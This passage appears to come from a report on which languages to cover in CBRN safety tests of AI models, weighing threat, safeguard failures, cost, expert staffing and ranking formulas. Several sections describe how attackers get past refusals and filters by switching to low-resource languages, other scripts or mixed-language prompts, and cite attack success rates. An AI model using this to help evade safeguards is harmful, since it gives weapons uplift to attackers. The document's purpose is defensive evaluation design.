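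*HaloGuard 1.0* reports two kinds of error separately for 17 languages: harmful text the filter misses and harmless text it blocks. Both errors matter because a filter that blocked every message in Zulu would miss no harmful text but would be useless to Zulu speakers. The 17 languages include Czech, Thai and Swedish but not Zulu, Hausa or any other language of sub-Saharan Africa.

Testing only the finished product could hide a weakness in the model's refusals or in the filter. Suppose the model fails to refuse 30% of harmful requests in some language and the filter misses 10%. If the two fail independently, 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of requests get through. If every request the filter misses is one the model answers, 10% get through. Both layers learned mainly from English, so some overlap is likely, and separate tests can't show how much. An evaluator therefore needs results for the model alone,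 the filter alone and the two together.

The result for the model alone matters because a developer might loosen the filters for trusted customers, and people who download an open-weight model can leave them out. The result for the filter alone shows whether it would still catch harmful requests if someone found a way past the model's refusals. Researchers can also confuse the two layers. *CultureGuard* left GPT-4o out of one comparison because OpenAI's filters kept blocking the test prompts. Counting those blocks as refusals would overstate how often the model itself refuses.

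### Weak safeguards and poor answers

The language with the weakest safeguards isn't necessarily the one in which an attacker gets the most help, because the model may also give worse answers there. A simple way to combine the two is

exposure = answer quality × safeguard failure rate

The failure rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Answer quality runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best answer the model can give in any language. Multiplying the two gives the average help an attacker gets per request. The values in this table are invented.

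| Text available in the language | Answer quality | Safeguard failure rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Some | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Very little | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The language with some text is the most exposed. Its safeguards fail five times as often as those in the language with a lot of text, while its answers are still more than half as good. In the language with very little text, safeguards fail three times as often again, but the answers are only a fifth as good.

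This result depends heavily on the 0.1 for answer quality in the last language. If that figure were above about 0.17 (0.05 ÷ 0.30), the last language would be the most exposed. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the real figure could be well above 0.17. It scores the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. The smaller of two Llama models averaged 3.93 in high-resource languages and 2.67 in low-resource ones, and the larger averaged 4.60 and 4.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, the larger model's scores are 0.90 and 0.75. With 0.75 in the table instead of 0.1, exposure in the last language would be 0.225, more than four times that of any other.

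The low-resource languages in that study may have more text than assumed in the last row, and answering general questions correctly is easier than writing a usable laboratory protocol. A partly correct protocol may be useless. For CBRN tests, it would be better to define answer quality as the chance that an answer is good enough to act on, which could be close to zero in a language where the model writes fluently but mixes up quantities.

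Weak refusals in a language do not necessarily mean that the model understands it poorly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied three small open models in 23 languages and concluded that they detect harmful requests but do not act on that information. If the same is true of larger models, which the study did not test, a model could give good answers in a language but refuse weakly in it. Evaluators therefore have to measure both answer quality and refusals. As models improve in low-resource languages, poor answers will offer less protection.

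### Attackers can change language

An attacker who can use all three languages in the table, directly or through a translation program, can choose the one with the highest exposure, 0.050, rather than face the average. If the developer improves the safeguards in that language until they fail only 2% of the time, its exposure falls by 80%, to 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010. But the attacker can then switch to the language with very little text, where exposure is 0.030, so the highest exposure available to them falls by only 40%.

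In the early GPT-4 tests, switching between Zulu, Scots Gaelic and the other languages raised the attack success rate to nearly 80%, higher than in any single language, because safeguards failed on different requests in different languages. The τ term in the Stanford equation describes these request-specific differences, and Zhang and colleagues found that language and type of harm together explained only 8% of its variation. Testing only the language with the worst average would therefore miss many failures that occur in other languages.

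Many attackers won't think of switching languages, and a long exchange through a translation program is slow and prone to errors. Some people in the published misuse cases did use models in languages they didn't know. One Chinese-speaking operator, for example, recruited informants in Syrian Arabic, but he did so to reach people, not to get past safeguards. Still, a capable attacker who meets a refusal in English has an obvious reason to try another language, and trying takes little effort.

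Safeguard tests therefore need to cover more languages than capability tests, including languages such as Scots Gaelic that hardly any plausible attacker depends on. Kanepajs and colleagues similarly advise the EU that developers should report capability in its 24 official languages but vulnerability to jailbreaks in all languages.

Nobody can test all 7,000 languages, and Kanepajs and colleagues add that mixtures of languages could push the number into the millions. The practical list is shorter because an attacker who relies on translation software can use only the languages it supports, about 250 for Google Translate, and the model has to understand the language well enough to give a useful answer. Running prompts in that many languages is affordable. Kanepajs and colleagues spent about $135 on model access for their 24 languages and five models, although checking the translations properly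 would have cost far more. Running a short test in each of these languages, as a minimum safety check, would be more likely to find a gap an attacker could use than testing ten languages thoroughly.

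## Cost, experts and handling rules

Prompting a model in another language costs almost nothing, about half a cent per answer in the test of 24 European languages. Most of the cost of adding a language is the time people spend writing or translating the questions, checking them and judging the answers. For CBRN tests, those people also have to know the science and be allowed to see the material.

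### What one more language costs

The estimates below compare a cheap test and an expensive one for a single language. Only the price of machine translation comes from a published source. The other amounts are illustrative and follow from these assumptions:

- **Translated test.** This is a safeguard test of 300 harmful prompts, which a computer translates from English. A bilingual reviewer earns $50 to $100 an hour and spends four minutes checking each prompt. The model answers every prompt three times. An LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) marks all 900 answers, and the reviewer rechecks 150 of them at four minutes each.
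- **Expert-written test.** This is a capability test of 100 questions that need long answers. Experts earn $100 to $200 an hour and spend five to ten hours writing each question and its marking guide. Two others review each question for an hour. Twelve more spend 20 hours each answering the questions without the model, as a human baseline. The model answers three times, and two graders spend 20 minutes each on every answer.

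| Part | How often | Translated test | Expert-written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the questions | Once | $1 | $50,000–$200,000 |
| Expert or bilingual review | Once | $1,000–$2,000 | $20,000–$40,000 |
| Human baseline | Once | None | $24,000–$48,000 |
| Security and legal advice | Once | None | $20,000–$100,000 |
| Running the model three times | Every model | $10–$100 | $10–$100 |
| Grading | Every model | $500–$1,000 | $20,000–$40,000 |
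| **Total for the first model** | | **$1,500–$3,100** | **$134,000–$428,000** |
| **Each later model** | | **$510–$1,100** | **$20,000–$40,000** |

An evaluator could run the translated test in roughly a hundred languages for the price of one expert-written test. After six to ten models, grading the expert-written test has cost more than all the one-off work, and a developer that tests several versions a year would soon test that many.

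Questions also become less useful as they leak into training data, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends replacing them regularly. Replacing a fifth of the expert-written questions each year would take 140 to 240 hours and cost $14,000 to $48,000, not including a new baseline.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the best published figure for the cost of writing questions. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons cost over $200,000, or about $48 each. At $100 an hour, $48 pays for less than half an hour of work, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question, so some contributors may not have charged for their time. At that price, 100 questions would cost about $5,000 instead of at least $50,000. The saving comes from the multiple-choice format, which gives much less evidence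 of whether a model can explain a procedure.

The baseline of twelve experts follows *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which OpenAI had twelve people with doctorates answer 52 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. OpenAI compared its models with the 80th-percentile expert score, which was 54%. In a language with only four available experts, that score would depend almost entirely on one or two people.

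Researchers seldom publish what an uplift study costs, but the cost can be roughly estimated from the study's design. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a trial in which experts and novices answered questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse, making six groups. If each group had 25 people working ten hours, at $100 to $200 an hour for experts and $25 for novices, their pay alone would come to about $94,000 to $169,000. The evaluator would also have to find 75 experts who speak the language being tested. A laboratory trial would cost far more. If the 153 people in the Cambridge trial had each worked 20 hours a week for eight weeks at $25 an hour, their pay would have come to $612,000, not counting laboratory space, staff or materials.

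### Translation

Translating an existing expert-written test is cheaper than writing a new one. There seems to be no public price for translating weapons-related material. If a question and its marking guide total 300 words and a specialist charges 20 to 40 cents a word, 100 questions would cost $6,000 to $12,000. The translated test would still omit what the English original omits, such as local suppliers and regulations.

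Machine translation costs almost nothing by comparison. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, put the price at $4.20 per 1,000 items, or about $97 for 2,113 items in 11 languages. That excludes the cost of repairs. In the two question sets for which they kept records, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first, and four still failed after repeated attempts. Across all seven sets, 1.2% of the translations that had passed the format checks were still in English. In a pilot, one of the translating models also produced what looked like refusals instead of translations. Refusals would probably be a bigger problem with questions about nerve agents.

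Machine translation quality also varies a lot by language. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on 2,100 sentences about COVID-19, about a third of them from medical papers. They called a system usable for a language if it met the thresholds on two automatic scores that measure overlap with a human translation, and borderline if it met only one. At least one system was usable for translating English into each of Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The best system for Farsi was borderline, and no system was better than borderline for Hausa, Pashto or Somali. The study did not include Korean or Japanese.

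Translation into English was better for nearly every language, and for Farsi it was clearly usable. A chemist who reads only English could therefore grade machine-translated Farsi answers. The danger is that the grader would have no reason to doubt a mistranslation that reads naturally. When translating from Oromo, GPT-5.4 turned a study of pigs, ducks and chickens into one of sheep, donkeys and chickens. If a translation changed a reagent in the same way, the grader would blame the model under test.

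A translation service can also change between tests. On one of the two scores, Google's Somali-to-English translations fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026. An evaluator who used the service to grade Somali answers each year could have mistaken the drop in translation quality for a sharp drop in the model's ability.

### People who know both the subject and the language

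The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators need deep expertise in the weapons field and native fluency in the language. A translator with no scientific training may choose the everyday word for "culture" or "base" and change a question's meaning. A chemist with only a reading knowledge of the language may recognise every reagent but miss that an instruction is ambiguous about which flask to heat. A translator and a chemist can divide the work, but the chemist then sees only what the translator chose to mention.

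Bilingual reviewers are hard to find even for harmless text. Al Sahili and colleagues planned a human check of just 15 items in each of their 11 languages, and had no verified results when they published. Bansal and colleagues had people check translations from only four of their study's languages, citing the expense and the difficulty of finding reviewers.

Each extra requirement shrinks the pool of experts. Suppose that 5,000 scientists in a country have the right expertise, 1% of them are native Farsi speakers, and 30% of those would do the work. That leaves 15 people, which is just enough for the expert-written test if one person writes the questions, two review them and later grade the answers, and the other twelve take the test to provide a baseline. The first three can't take it because they have seen the questions. If only a fifth of the 15 can get a security clearance, the three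 who remain could write and review the questions, but nobody would be left to take the test.

A clearance is a government's permission to see classified material. It usually requires citizenship and a background check that covers foreign relatives, contacts and travel. Many developers' tests are private but not classified, so they can do their own, lighter vetting. But the most dangerous questions are the most likely to require cleared staff. The Forum lists such staff among the needs of multilingual testing.

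The languages of greatest security interest may therefore be the hardest to staff. A chemist who studied in Tehran knows how Iranian chemists talk about their work, but probably has relatives and former colleagues in Iran, which would make a security clearance slower or impossible. Someone who grew up speaking Farsi in Los Angeles may be easier to clear but may never have discussed chemistry in it. Recruiting from the diaspora helps with both kinds of expert, though people who left decades ago may use dated terms, and those with family in the country could come under pressure from its government.

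Nobody seems to have published how many such experts exist, so the size of the problem is a guess, and it differs between languages. South Korea has its own AI safety institute and defence scientists, so Korean should be fairly easy to staff, except for expertise in North Korea's separate technical vocabulary. Singapore and Taiwan have many Mandarin speakers. Farsi has no comparable partner country, so it is probably the hardest to staff of the languages that tied on threat.

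### Export controls and dangerous questions

Export controls may prevent an evaluator from showing test questions to a suitable expert. The Frontier Model Forum points to two sets of American rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Giving controlled information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even within the United States, though permanent residents are generally exempt. A developer might therefore need a licence before showing an Arabic question to a Jordanian chemist on a work visa, or sending one to an institute in Seoul.

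The rules mostly don't cover information that is already public, so a question based on a published paper is usually safe to share. Li and colleagues had outside lawyers check their questions against both sets of rules before publishing them. A developer that adds unpublished detail to make a test realistic would have less freedom to share it.

Test questions can be dangerous even when sharing them is legal. *Hashmarks* (2023) explains that a public bioterrorism test with answers would amount to an FAQ on the subject. Li and colleagues had two additional experts judge whether each of their biology and chemistry questions was too sensitive to release, and held back 122 biology questions.

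With each added language, test material can leak in more places, including through translators, translation services and the platforms where graders work. In the joint test of safeguards led by Singapore, Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese with Microsoft's translator inside Excel to keep the data secure. A native speaker had to correct the translations heavily because the software often produced Mandarin instead. That compromise was reasonable for questions about privacy and copyright. For questions about pathogens, it would be safer to run an open translation model on an isolated computer, although the evaluator would probably have to accept more errors.

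Evaluators may also be able to avoid the most dangerous questions. Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, or that someone would need first. In their tests, two open models scored about the same on the 122 withheld questions as on the public ones. Two small comparisons in English are not enough to establish a general rule, but if the same holds elsewhere, evaluators could do most of their multilingual testing with questions that ordinary bilingual scientists are allowed to see.

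### How far LLM judges can replace people

An LLM judge would help with cost and secrecy, since it grades in seconds and can run on the developer's own computers. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tests for AI agents, recommends designs that evaluators can run in large numbers, partly because grading by hand is slow.

The joint test shows how much a judge's reliability can depend on the language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's verdicts with those of human graders in all ten languages. The judge and the graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages.

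| Language | Answers on which the judge and human graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The amount of text in a language doesn't predict these rates. Japanese had the worst rate despite having plenty of text, and Kiswahili stayed at or below 5% with little. Cantonese also stayed at or below 5%, but its prompts left out jailbreaks, the category with the most disagreement in the other languages. Despite the low rate, the Canadian graders found serious faults in the Cantonese judging. For example, the judge accepted answers that encouraged a harmful idea as long as they gave no detailed steps.

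The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge often accepted these answers, which makes a model look safer than it is. If the judge found 90% of Japanese answers acceptable, and all of the 18.9% were harmful answers that it had missed, the true rate would be 71.1%. If it wrongly accepted as many answers as it wrongly rejected, the true rate would still be 90%. Evaluators therefore need to know which way the judge errs as well as how often.

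These rates probably overstate the problem for today's best judges. Singapore's institute chose its judge partly because it was cheap, and has not named it. There were also few human graders, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Al Sahili and colleagues studied a simpler task, deciding whether a prompt is harmful, and found that a small open model was right 88.7% of the time in English and between 85.2% and 88.4% in the other languages. Judging whether a long answer would help someone is harder, and language may affect accuracy more on that task.

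None of this tested whether a judge can recognise a correct answer about weapons. OpenAI did use a judge to grade long answers about biological threats, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A biosecurity expert checked the grades, and OpenAI revised the marking guide and the judge in response. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to repeat such checks in every language.

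Checking a judge costs much less than replacing it with people. On the earlier assumptions, two experts could check it on 200 answers for $13,000 to $27,000. Checking 30 answers from each later model would cost $2,000 to $4,000, a tenth of the cost of full grading. Thirty answers would be enough to notice if the judge began to get a third of them wrong, but not if its error rate rose from 5% to 10%. The evaluator still needs two experts in the language, but only for a few days a year.

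### Sharing the work

The Frontier Model Forum sees national AI safety institutes as natural partners because they can recruit local experts and provide secure facilities. The joint test shows that this works for ordinary harms. Institutes and government offices prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts, and each graded one to three languages. They covered Farsi even though no Iranian body took part. But an institute that can find people to grade answers about tax evasion may have no experts on nerve agents. It would then need help from its country's defence laboratories, which may not want to help a foreign company.

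Partners could avoid some of the export rules by sharing scores instead of questions. A South Korean team could write its own questions in Korean from a general outline, keep them in Seoul, and send back only the results. But a model might score lower in Korean because the Korean questions were harder. Adding the same set of harmless science questions to the test in each language would help evaluators tell whether a lower score came from harder questions or from the model being less capable in that language.

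Developers could also share the cost of one private test. If six developers split the one-off costs of the expert-written test, each would pay between $19,000 and $65,000. But sharing the test would make a leak more likely. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking the questions in a given year, the chance of at least one of the six leaking them would be 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. A neutral host that ran the test on its own computers would reduce that risk, but developers would have to give the host access to unreleased models with their refusals removed.

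*Hashmarks* proposes a way to share a test without revealing the answers. The test's makers publish each answer only as a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from the answer but very hard to reverse. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether the codes match. This works only for short answers with a single exact form, so it can't grade a long protocol. It also doesn't protect multiple-choice questions, since anyone could hash all four options. It would be harder to use in languages such as Arabic or Russian, where one correct word can take many endings or spellings and each produces a different code.

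## Turning the criteria into a ranked list

An evaluator who has estimated threat, capability, safeguards and cost for each language still has to combine the estimates. The Frontier Model Forum offers two lists of criteria, one for coverage in general and one for the languages that get the fullest testing. Both include speaker population and the diversity of language families and scripts. The general list adds low-resource status, regional threat activity, and the likelihood that adversaries will exploit weaker safeguards. The list for the fullest testing adds the presence of risk actors and "resource availability". The Forum then suggests three coverage tiers, with all languages in a tier tested to the same depth.

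| Tier | Languages | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A high-priority set chosen by the criteria | Full capability testing |
| Basic | Additional languages | Basic capability testing |
| Floor | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety test, plus some research funding |

The Forum doesn't set weights for the criteria or say how many languages belong in each tier or what a basic test contains, so two evaluators could follow the brief faithfully and choose quite different languages. Some of the criteria also conflict. For example, Hausa is a low-resource language, which is a reason to test safeguards in it, but the shortage of Hausa test material and experts is a reason to leave it out of the top tier.

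Weighting the criteria would not be enough, because they describe different things. Speaker numbers and threat activity affect how much harmful use happens in a language. Low-resource status affects what a test is likely to find and what it costs. Diversity depends on the whole set of languages, so Dutch adds diversity to a list of Asian languages but almost none to a list that already includes German.

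### Adding and multiplying

The most familiar way to combine criteria is a weighted sum. The evaluator scores each language on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. This is easy to explain, and people who disagree can argue about the weights. But it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another, which makes little sense when choosing languages to test. If almost nobody who means harm would use a language, a test in that language is of little use, even if the result is surprising.

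An expected-value score avoids this by multiplying:

score = T × G / C

T is the language's share of plausible harmful use outside English, since English gets a test anyway. (In the earlier invented table of attackers, Arabic, Russian and French scored 12.6, 9 and 1.8, which would make their shares 54%, 38% and 8%.) G is the chance that a test in the language would reveal materially more risk than the English test did, and C is the cost of the test. T × G is the expected share of harmful use for which the test would uncover a risk that the English test missed. Dividing by C gives that share per unit of money. This is ordinary cost-effectiveness reasoning applied to a new problem, not a method that the Forum recommends.

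The example below uses five imaginary languages and a budget of 10 units. If one unit is about $50,000, four of the costs fall within the earlier estimate for an expert-written test, and Delta's cost is closer to that of translating and grading an existing test. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Language | T | G | C | T + G | T × G | T × G / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
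| Bravo | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.0113 |
| Charlie | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.0125 |
| Delta | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Echo | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0040 |

Echo ranks first when T and G are added, but last by expected-value score. Only 2% of harmful use is in Echo, so even a test that was certain to find something would score 0.020, less than a test in Alpha.

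The two methods also spend the budget differently. An evaluator who works down the T + G column starts with Echo and then faces a tie between Bravo and Charlie. Choosing Bravo leaves enough budget for Alpha, and the three tests are worth 0.087 in total. Choosing Charlie leaves enough for Delta, for a total of 0.097. The best set is Bravo and Charlie, which use the whole budget and are worth 0.120.

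No choice of weights for T and G puts all five languages in the same order as T × G, though better weights would help. T must have less than 63.6% of the weight to put Bravo above Alpha, but more than 64.1% to put Alpha above Echo.

Multiplying also has a weakness, because a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. If an evaluator enters T = 0 for Hausa because no published misuse case involves it, Hausa will stay at the bottom whatever anyone learns about the model. The lack of published cases is weak evidence, so giving every language a small minimum T based on its number of users would be safer.

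Working down the list by score also doesn't always find the best set, because tests can't be split. Suppose that Delta were not available and that Alpha's T were 0.40, which would give Alpha the highest score. The evaluator would choose Alpha and Charlie, worth 0.115, and have one unit left, which isn't enough for another test. Bravo and Charlie would still be worth 0.120. It is easy to check every combination that fits the budget when there are five languages, and a short computer program can do it for forty.

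### Errors in the estimates

If Alpha's T is really 0.40 and Delta is available, Alpha is worth 0.040 and the best set becomes Alpha, Charlie and Delta. Together they cost 10 and are worth 0.125, compared with 0.120 for Bravo and Charlie. This set becomes the best once Alpha's T passes 0.35, and nobody estimating the languages of weapons programmes and armed groups could reliably tell 0.30 from 0.35.

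Charlie is in the best set either way, and its G could fall from 0.30 to about 0.17 before any set without it did better. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident about allocating six units to Charlie. The choice for the other four units is close to even, since Bravo is worth 0.045 and Alpha and Delta together are worth 0.040. A published ranking would be more useful if it included turning points like these, because critics could then see which estimates are worth disputing.

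Larger errors could reorder the whole list. If T and G are each off by a factor of two, T × G could be off by a factor of four. Charlie's score is only about three times Echo's, so errors of that size could reverse even the top and bottom of the table. The best argument for the Forum's tiers is that sorting languages into three groups requires much less precision than ranking them from first to fortieth, although languages near a boundary will still be hard to place.

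G also depends on the English result. As explained earlier, it is close to zero for every language once a model has crossed a developer's threshold in English, and highest when the English result falls just short of it.

### Overlap between related languages

The table treats the five tests as independent, but some languages are so similar that testing one reveals much of what testing the other would. For example, Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, is very close to the Farsi of Iran. Suppose Bravo and Charlie are that similar, and testing Charlie halves the chance that a Bravo test would reveal anything new, from 0.45 to 0.225. Adding Bravo to Charlie then adds 0.0225 instead of 0.045, for a total of 0.0975. The best set becomes Alpha, Charlie and Delta, which is worth 0.115.

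A modest overlap is enough to change the answer, because Bravo loses its place once its G drops below 0.40, a fall of about a ninth. A second test in a closely related language may also be cheaper, because the same experts can work on both. If Bravo's cost fell to 2, the evaluator could afford Bravo, Charlie and Delta, but together they would be worth only 0.1075.

The Forum's criterion of language-family diversity is meant to prevent this kind of duplication, but family is only a rough guide to similarity. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) used a database of grammatical features covering 2,467 languages and dialects, and found that for 32% of them, the most similar language belonged to a different family. Languages in the same family can also be quite different, as Hindi is from German and Dutch.

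Ploeger and colleagues measure the distance between each pair of languages by comparing features such as word order and whether a language has articles. They then build a sample one language at a time, using one of two rules. MaxSum adds the language with the greatest total distance from those already in the sample. MaxMin adds the language whose nearest neighbour in the sample is farthest away. Suppose a sample contains Korean and Arabic. One candidate is 0.2 from Korean and 0.9 from Arabic, and another is 0.5 from both. MaxSum picks the first, because its total distance is 1.1 rather than 1.0. MaxMin picks the second, because the first is too similar to Korean.

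The choice of sample can greatly change the result of an evaluation. Ploeger and colleagues tested how well one model translated 89 languages into English and found an average quality score of 32.7. The 20 languages that researchers use most often averaged 46.6, while samples of 20 chosen by MaxMin and MaxSum averaged 31.5 and 30.1. The MaxSum average is lowest because that rule favors extremes, and the researchers suggest using it for worst-case estimates. An earlier survey, *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024), found that studies claiming a diverse set of languages varied widely in how diverse their sets were.

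Safety evaluators also tend to test whichever languages are convenient, so the warning applies to them. The sampling rules transfer less well, because they are designed to represent all languages equally, regardless of who speaks them. Ploeger and colleagues found that Tariana, a language from a remote part of north-western Brazil, would add the most diversity to three of five well-known benchmarks. They don't recommend adding it to every benchmark, and they suggest narrowing the pool of candidates first. Tariana's T would be practically zero for a CBRN test.

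Similar grammar also doesn't guarantee similar safeguards. In the tests on closed models described earlier, model families differed in which languages they were weak in, which grammar alone can't explain. But MaxMin works with any measure of distance, so an evaluator could define the distance between two languages as the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses in one and answers in the other. If that distance were near zero, only one of the two languages would need a full safeguard test. Nobody appears to have built a table of these distances for CBRN prompts, though a quick screen would supply the data.

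Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one language. The Forum lists attacks that write a request in a different alphabet or mix two languages in one prompt, and it wants results broken down by dialect and script where they matter. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, for example, and a filter trained on the Devanagari script might miss what they write. Hindi in Latin letters should have its own row in the table for safeguard tests, but probably not for capability tests, because the model's knowledge of chemistry is unlikely to depend much on the alphabet.

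### Counting speakers or counting languages

Researchers who study how well language technology serves the world have a formula with a similar structure to T × G. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, give each language a utility u, which is how well a system performs in it as a fraction of the best possible performance. They also give it a share of demand:

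d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

Here n is the number of speakers, and the exponent τ (tau) sets how much that number affects demand, d. Demand is proportional to the number of speakers when τ = 1 and the same for every language when τ = 0. The global score is the sum of d × u, so bringing a language up to perfect performance would add d × (1 − u). This product of demand and shortfall is a natural measure of priority.

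The last three columns of the next table give n^τ × (1 − u) for three invented languages, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Language | Speakers | Utility | τ = 1 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 million | 0.9 | 90,000,000 | 382 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 30 million | 0.3 | 21,000,000 | 685 | 0.7 |
| Small | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 62 | 1.0 |

Each value of τ puts a different language first, as Blasi and colleagues found with real data. Counting speakers favours languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Counting languages equally favours very small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri, and a balance between the two favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. *GlobalBench* (2023) uses τ = 0.4 to rank 6,671 languages by how poorly technology serves them. That choice is a judgement about fairness, so no measurement could show it to be right.

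For dangerous-capability tests, the right value of τ depends on the purpose of the test. When evaluators estimate how many unknown individuals might misuse a model in each language, τ should be 1, because the expected number of attackers rises in proportion to the number of users. For a minimum safeguard test, τ should be closer to 0, because an attacker with a translation program can use a small language as easily as a large one.

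Ranking languages for capability tests differs from ranking them for language technology in two ways. First, demand for a good translation program comes from all of a language's speakers, while catastrophic misuse comes from a few people who may be concentrated in one group. Arabic's T depends more on two armed organisations than on the language's 400 million speakers. Second, poor performance raises a language's priority in Blasi and colleagues' formula but usually lowers it in a capability test, because a model that writes bad chemistry in Warlpiri is less dangerous in that language. An evaluator who borrowed a ranking of poorly served languages would therefore spend the capability budget on the languages in which the model is least able to help anyone. That ranking would be a better starting point for safeguard tests.

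Blasi and colleagues also found that the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Without an explicit rule for choosing languages, safety evaluators could easily repeat this pattern, since rich countries have more institutes, experts and customers.

### Government lists of priority languages

Governments have ranked languages by security importance for decades, so an evaluator might borrow one of their lists. DLNSEO, the US defence department's language office, includes three in its *2025 NSEP Annual Report* (NSEP is its programme for training civilians). American students can win scholarships to study any of 65 languages and groups of languages, which the office doesn't rank. A scheme that teaches professional English recruited native speakers of nine important languages: Arabic, Mandarin, Hausa, Kazakh, Korean,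 Farsi, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian. A university programme produces graduates in six: Arabic, Mandarin, Korean, Farsi, Portuguese and Russian.

Arabic, Mandarin, Korean, Farsi and Russian are on all three lists. They are also the five languages that rank below English for CBRN weapons, based on the evidence on threats. This agreement counts for less because much of that evidence came from the same government.

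The lists also measure something different from T. A government needs to train speakers of a language when it has too few of them, so its lists reflect supply as well as danger. DLNSEO encourages study in Mexico, Colombia and Senegal, but the list of 65 omits Spanish and French, probably because plenty of Americans already speak them. An AI evaluator who copied the list would leave out two of the world's most widely spoken languages for a reason unrelated to AI.

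Armed forces also need to talk to their allies. According to the Air Force Culture and Language Center, the ten most common languages among those accepted for a US Air Force language programme in 2025 included Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, but not Farsi. The scholarship list also has separate entries for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand each other, and for Moldovan and Romanian, which are two names for the same language.

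The defence department's main list covers too long a period to be useful for choosing which languages to test. DLNSEO's *Readiness Reporting* explains that officials draw up lists of priority countries and languages, then use them to produce a strategic list with an outlook of 10 to 15 years. That suits a department whose linguists need years of training, but a developer may release several models in one year, and each may be strong or weak in different languages.

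A government programme can also drop a language for reasons unrelated to threat. According to slides from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, STARTALK, which taught 81,000 students and teachers, went from 12 languages to five in 2022 and two in 2025, with its funding ending in 2026. The slides include a question about how to measure return on investment, but nothing in them suggests that the ten dropped languages had become less important to security.

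Evaluators can still use these lists as a check. If a language is on every government list but near the bottom of the evaluator's own, the evaluator should be able to explain why. The lists also contain evidence about the cost of testing. The scheme for native speakers recruited in nine languages in 2025, but none of the 18 people it admitted spoke Farsi or Hausa. DLNSEO doesn't say how many speakers of each language applied, so this only hints that qualified people are scarce. Lists from other governments, such as Japan's or India's, would make the check depend less on American priorities.

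### A safety floor for safeguard tests

T × G / C is a reasonable rule for capability tests but a poor one for safeguards. Echo's T is 0.02 because few plausible attackers work in Echo. But any attacker with a translation program can submit a request in Echo, so its low share of ordinary harmful use is little protection.

The formula can be adjusted to show how much this matters. If s is the share of attackers who would switch languages after a refusal, the share who might use a given language becomes

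T′ = T + s × (1 − T)

If one attacker in ten would switch, Echo's share rises from 0.02 to 0.118, while Alpha's rises from 0.30 to 0.37. If every attacker would switch, T′ is 1 for all five languages, so T no longer affects the ranking. Echo would then come first if G for safeguards were the same as in the table. Nobody knows the real value of s, and it could rise quickly if a particular weakness became public.

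The adjusted formula still adds together the benefits of separate tests. That may be wrong for safeguards, because attackers who can switch languages will move from one where the developer has fixed the safeguards to one where it hasn't, as in the earlier exposure example.

Every language in scope should therefore get a safety floor, a minimum safeguard test that doesn't depend on its rank. The Forum proposes one for its third tier but doesn't say what it should contain. The translated test from the previous section, with 300 harmful prompts, would be a sensible starting point. If a model refused all 300, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that the model's true failure rate on prompts of that kind was below 1%, assuming that the translations were accurate and the failures independent. If it refused all of only 50 prompts, the evaluator could only rule out rates above about 6%.

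The floor can be cheap because most languages don't need a human reviewer at first. On the earlier assumptions, machine translation and model access would cost $11 to $101 per language, or roughly $3,000 to $25,000 for the 250 or so languages that a translation program supports. Adding a bilingual reviewer and a check on the LLM judge for every language would bring the total to between $375,000 and $775,000. It would be cheaper to run the automatic version everywhere and pay reviewers only where the failure rate is high or the answers look strange. It would also be wise to have them check a few languages where the results look fine, since a mistranslated prompt can make a model appear safe.

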